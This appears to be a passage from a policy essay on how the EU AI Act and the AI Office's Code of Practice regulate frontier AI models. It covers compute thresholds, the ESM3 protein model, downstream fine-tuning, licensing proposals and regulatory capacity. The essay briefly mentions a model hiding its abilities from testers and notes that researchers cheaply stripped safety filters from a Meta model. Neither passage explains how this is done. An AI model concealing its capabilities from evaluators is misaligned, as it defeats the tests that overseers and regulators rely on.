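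Anderljung gave a similar reason in the interview, saying that regulators need a way to identify the most capable systems before they are developed, without having to test them. He suggested looking at data and algorithms alongside compute.

The defence works better for models that the threshold includes unnecessarily than for those it misses. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its provider has to do some paperwork and perhaps argue with the Commission. But the provider of a dangerous model below it avoids the extra duties unless the Commission notices the model and designates it, and the Commission has given low priority to the criteria for doing so. The Act's rules for high-risk uses may cover some of the embedded systems that worry Hacker and colleagues, but those rules do not start to apply until December 2027.

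There is also disagreement about which compute to count. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, include compute used to improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave this out, because it was usually only about 1% of the total and developers repeat such training many times. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. As companies rely more on these later stages, the Act's broader count looks safer.

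Even good criteria for identifying models with systemic risk require accurate information from providers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results.

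### A protein model below the line

ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, is a good test of the filter. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could speed up vaccine development, but might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. Other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the real-world risk, because an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory.

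The reported training compute is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues give this figure for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. By the formula above, however, that version would have needed only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version is the hardest to control because anyone can download it, while the larger ones are available only through the developer's own service. Its training compute is probably also well below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission normally starts to consider a model general-purpose.

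Lowering the 10^25 threshold would not bring ESM3 under the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is expected to generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission also can't designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk unless it first accepts that the model is general-purpose, even though Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and revise its guidelines. A slower option would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a specialised model directly.

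Anderljung and Korinek wanted to look at training data in cases like this. They pointed out that the American executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were less sure that a lower threshold was a good idea. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many developers. There is also less evidence in biology that more compute makes a model more capable.

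### Models that someone else modifies

A safe model can also become dangerous after another company modifies it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung considered these downstream developers in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). Such developers can raise the risk by making the model more capable or weakening its safeguards, which can undermine the rules for the original developer. But they are numerous and varied, so regulating all of them directly could be impractical and discourage innovation.

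The three authors expected governments would need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They thought direct rules for downstream developers might also be justified where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Governments could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify when a downstream developer is liable for harm.

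The Commission's guidelines reflect the same concern about overburdening small companies. A downstream developer becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It expects this to happen only in exceptional cases.

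For the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, a third of the training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. That much compute would cost about $8 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Yet researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's models for less than $200. A modification can therefore cost about 40,000 times less than one that would trigger the presumption and still remove the protections that made a model acceptable.

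The one-third rule measures how much compute a modification uses, whereas Williams, Schuett and Anderljung were concerned with how much it raises the risk. The Commission could still treat a modification that uses little compute as significant, since the guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment. If it does not, the law relies on the original provider to anticipate what others might do to its model, which is hardest when it has published the weights.

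## Whether the Act's duties are enough for frontier risks

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the Act relies mainly on its provider to find the dangers and deal with them. In 2023 Anderljung wanted the government to have more say. He made his proposals before the Act's text was final, so any judgment of the Act based on them is an inference rather than his stated view.

### What Anderljung proposed

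The regime has three parts. Experts from industry, academia and civil society write safety standards. The regulator can see what developers are building, for example through disclosure rules, a register of models and protection for whistleblowers. The government makes sure companies meet the standards.

Anderljung and Korinek said the standards should require developers to test, before release, whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether people can reliably control it. Independent experts should also examine the model with a "searching attitude", looking for flaws instead of running through a fixed set of tests. The results should determine whether and how the developer releases the model. After release, the developer should keep monitoring the model and repeat the assessment if it learns something important. It should also protect the model from theft, with stronger security for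 more capable models.

Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that the most common result would probably be release with conditions, where a developer might have to add safeguards or publish a tool that detects text written by its model. He wanted outsiders involved partly for their skills and partly because he thought the decisions were too important for a developer to make alone. OpenAI had about 50 people attack GPT-4 for six months to find its weaknesses. He called this "pretty good, but also not good enough", and expected the same effort to be badly inadequate for more capable models.

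### Licences and safety cases

A government can enforce such standards by making them binding and punishing companies that break them, which is how it regulates most industries. It can also require companies to get permission first. Anderljung's guess was that the ideal regime would use licences, and he was more confident of this than some of his co-authors on the white paper. His favourite version had up to three of them:

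- **Developer:** A company needs a licence to develop frontier models at all.
- **Deployment:** It needs another for each frontier model it releases.
- **Training:** It probably also needs one for each new model it trains, though he was less certain about this.

As with a new aircraft, the company would document that it met the requirements, and the regulator could send in independent people to check. At the 2023 rate, an AI regulator would have had fewer than a dozen releases a year to examine. To catch unlicensed developers, cloud companies could check whether their largest customers needed a licence and, if so, had one.

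Licences could also limit how quickly companies scale up. Suppose the limit is tenfold, and a company has shown that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is safe. It could then use up to 10^27 FLOP for its next model, but would have to show that that model was safe before going further. The regulator would also need access to the company. Banking supervisors can demand almost any document, and at some large banks an official sits in on certain meetings. Anderljung thought similar arrangements might help with AI.

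For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggested that governments might need to require a safety case, a developer's documented argument to a regulator that a system's risks are acceptable. The regulator would probe the evidence and decide how much risk to accept. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody can tell whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, for example, the company can release it if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the company has to prove safety. Anderljung and Korinek preferred to put the burden on companies because the risks are high and companies have far more technical expertise than regulators.

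Licences would not guarantee safety, because the tests behind them are imperfect. Anderljung compared testing to trying to falsify a scientific theory. Testers try hard to get a model to do something dangerous, and if they keep failing, that is some evidence that it can't. He said testers would be in "a very tough spot" with a model that hid its abilities.

### The Act's four duties

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties. The safety chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet them.

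- **Evaluation.** Providers must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Article 55 does not require outside testers, as Anderljung would have. Under the Code, a company that uses none has to justify this to the AI Office.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, but Article 55 does not say how much risk is acceptable. Companies that sign the Code promise to set criteria for this and to proceed only if their model meets them.
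- **Incident reports.** Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code normally allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It also covers the monitoring that Anderljung wanted before anyone gets hurt. Companies normally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.
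- **Cybersecurity.** Providers must protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Under the Code, this means at least stopping insiders and an outside group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code does not name foreign governments, though companies must consider any other attackers they expect. Anderljung thought that attempts at theft would increase as governments took more interest in these models.

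The Act therefore covers nearly everything on Anderljung's list of safety standards. It differs from his proposals mainly in when the regulator gets involved and who decides whether to release a model.

### Release without permission

The Act has no licences. It uses binding duties backed by penalties, and a company can release a model without the Commission's approval.

Companies that sign the AI Office's Code must write something much like a safety case. In a Model Report, they must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the company chooses the criteria, applies them and makes the decision. The AI Office gets the report by the day of release. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends an interim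 version with the justification.

In the earlier water-plant example, the company might publish the model's weights and send its report on a Monday, and an official might notice by Thursday that the tests of hacking ability were too weak. The Commission can demand more information, evaluate the model itself and eventually fine the company, but it can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Under a licensing regime, the official would have read the report before release. They might have missed the danger, as the company did, but if they had noticed it, they could have prevented the harm.

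Prior approval matters less for a model that stays on the company's servers, since the company can still withdraw it. But withdrawing it after a few days may be too late if the model can do enough damage in that time.

The Act avoids a problem that Anderljung and Korinek saw in the United States. They warned that the American government might learn that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, yet have no clear power to stop it. The Act explicitly gives the Commission the power to restrict a model's access to the EU market.

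### Models that stay inside the company

Anderljung wanted to regulate development as well as release. He and Korinek argued that developers can't leave safety until the end, because they may need to remove dangerous material from the training data. A company might also use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and someone could steal it during that time.

The Act only partly covers the period before a model's release. The duty to notify the Commission can begin during that period, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still used only for research and development.

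The AI Office's Code goes further. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model, including internally, only if its risks are acceptable. They must run lighter tests at chosen points, such as after a certain amount of training. Their promises on security and incident reporting also apply throughout the model's life. But the full risk assessment and the Model Report are due only when the model goes on the market. A company that uses its best model only internally may never have to produce either, unless the lighter tests lead it to do a full assessment.

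The AI Office might still hear about such a model indirectly. When a company reports on a model it is releasing, it must outline its development plans for the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. It must also describe any use of the released model to develop or test other models. This gives officials some warning, but much less control than a licence for each training run would. If the Act's definition excludes a model, the Commission may have trouble enforcing a promise the company made voluntarily.

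### Principles and rules

Article 55 leaves many details open, as did the drafts of the Act that Anderljung discussed in 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that AI specialists read phrases such as "sufficiently representative" data and wonder, "What does this even mean?" Technical standards would have to define such phrases. He worried that vague requirements might give companies too much leeway, but also that precise ones might become outdated.

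Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, examined this trade-off. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Drivers can easily tell whether they are obeying the limit, but 70 may be much too fast in fog. The principle covers fog, but drivers and police may disagree about what is reasonable. Similarly, if a law required a particular test for dangerous capabilities, a model might pass it and still be dangerous in some other way.

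Rules work best when regulators understand a risk and know what would reduce it. Principles work better when the risk is changing quickly and companies know more about it than regulators do. The choice is less clear when companies' interests differ from the public's, because companies may interpret a principle in their own favor but may also game a rule, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

Schuett and colleagues applied this reasoning to nine safety practices listed by the British government. They thought requirements for testing models should stay broad, because testing was still "more art than science" and companies were better at it than governments. They thought reporting requirements could already be specific, because regulators know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it.

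Overall, they advised starting with principles, having regulators and independent experts closely watch how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. More detailed rules could follow as good practice became clearer. They suggested that companies might have to submit safety cases before release and that some officials might work permanently in companies' offices. They took no position on licensing.

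The Code mostly fits this advice, though that does not prove the paper influenced it. Its reporting requirements are precise, such as the rule that companies must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Its requirements for tests and safeguards are broader and often use the terms "appropriate" and "state of the art". Each company also defines its own risk tiers, mainly by level of capability, and says what safeguards it would need at each tier.

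The Act follows the advice on oversight less closely. Writing a principle into law is easy, but somebody then has to judge whether each company's interpretation is good enough. Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators could do this, or soon would be able to, even where they couldn't have written detailed rules themselves. They wrote that a more rule-based approach might be better if that assumption is wrong.

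### Who is responsible inside a company

Commitment 8 of the AI Office's Code covers how companies divide responsibility for systemic risk, which was the subject of Anderljung's working group. *From Principles to Rules* had already listed a board-level risk committee, a central risk function and internal assurance among possible requirements, citing earlier work by Schuett. The Code includes a version of each but does not record who drafted which measure.

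It presumes that a company complies if it assigns four responsibilities in a way that suits its risks:

- **Oversight:** A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and supports it. That person can't also be in charge of research or products.
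- **Assurance:** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the whole process is adequate.

Suppose the head of product, who is responsible for a model's risks, wants to release it next week, but the tests of its hacking ability are unfinished. The chief risk officer has no product to launch, so has less reason to play down the problem when the board's committee asks about it. An auditor can later check whether the committee got the information it needed.

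Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team can't test a large model without computing power. Finally, companies must promote a "healthy risk culture". Possible signs include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities.

These arrangements make it harder for a company to overlook a risk, but the chief risk officer has no veto, so the company can hear a warning, decide the risk is acceptable and release the model anyway. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that outsiders should examine how companies make important decisions, and that oversight should depend as little as possible on trusting particular people. The Code calls for outside assurance only "as appropriate".

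### Too much or too little

Companies have some reason to complain that the AI Office's Code is too demanding. It defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a company that copies its most careful competitors may still fall short. Schuett and colleagues thought frontier developers could handle uncertain requirements because these companies were few and had millions of customers and valuations in the billions. A smaller company may struggle to work out what the Code requires, even though it is allowed to give less detail in its reports.

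The nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter, including Anderljung, shared part of this concern. In a joint statement on the day the Commission published the Code, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to narrow the scope with its existing tools, such as updating the threshold or giving providers a quick way to show that their models are exceptions. This was a joint position, but it fits Anderljung's 2023 view that the strictest rules should apply to very few companies.

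There is also a good case that the Code asks too little, because companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that governments, outside experts and the people affected would ultimately have to be involved in those decisions. The Code requires a company to say whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions, but a company could comply by saying that they don't. The reliance on self-declared information, which the civil society groups complained about, is a related weakness.

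Applying the Code to fewer companies would address most of the first complaint but none of the second, because the largest developers would still choose their own criteria.

In their statement, the chairs called the safety chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They had spent nine months writing it, so their praise is less informative than their criticism of the Commission, which had appointed them.

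### What the regulator needs

The chairs and vice-chairs thought the AI Office had excellent staff but far too few of them. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job", and the chairs proposed a separate unit for it. They also wanted the Commission to change how it hires. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, but it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly.

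They asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers to contact the AI Office anonymously, because existing legal protections were limited. This would let the regulator check what companies tell it. Anderljung and Korinek had also listed whistleblower protection among the ways to keep regulators informed.

The chairs suggested reviewing the Code, for example, every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In two years, at the growth rate that Anderljung and Korinek cited, the compute used to train notable systems would increase almost eighteenfold. The AI Office would therefore have to issue guidance between reviews, as the chairs recommended, and this requires staff who understand the latest models.

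The Commission's new powers depend on this expertise too. To judge a Model Report, an official has to know whether the testers tried hard enough to find what the model could do. Anderljung's licensing regime would need the same skills, but a staff shortage there would delay the approval of safe models, whereas under the Act dangerous models can reach the public before anyone at the AI Office has examined them.
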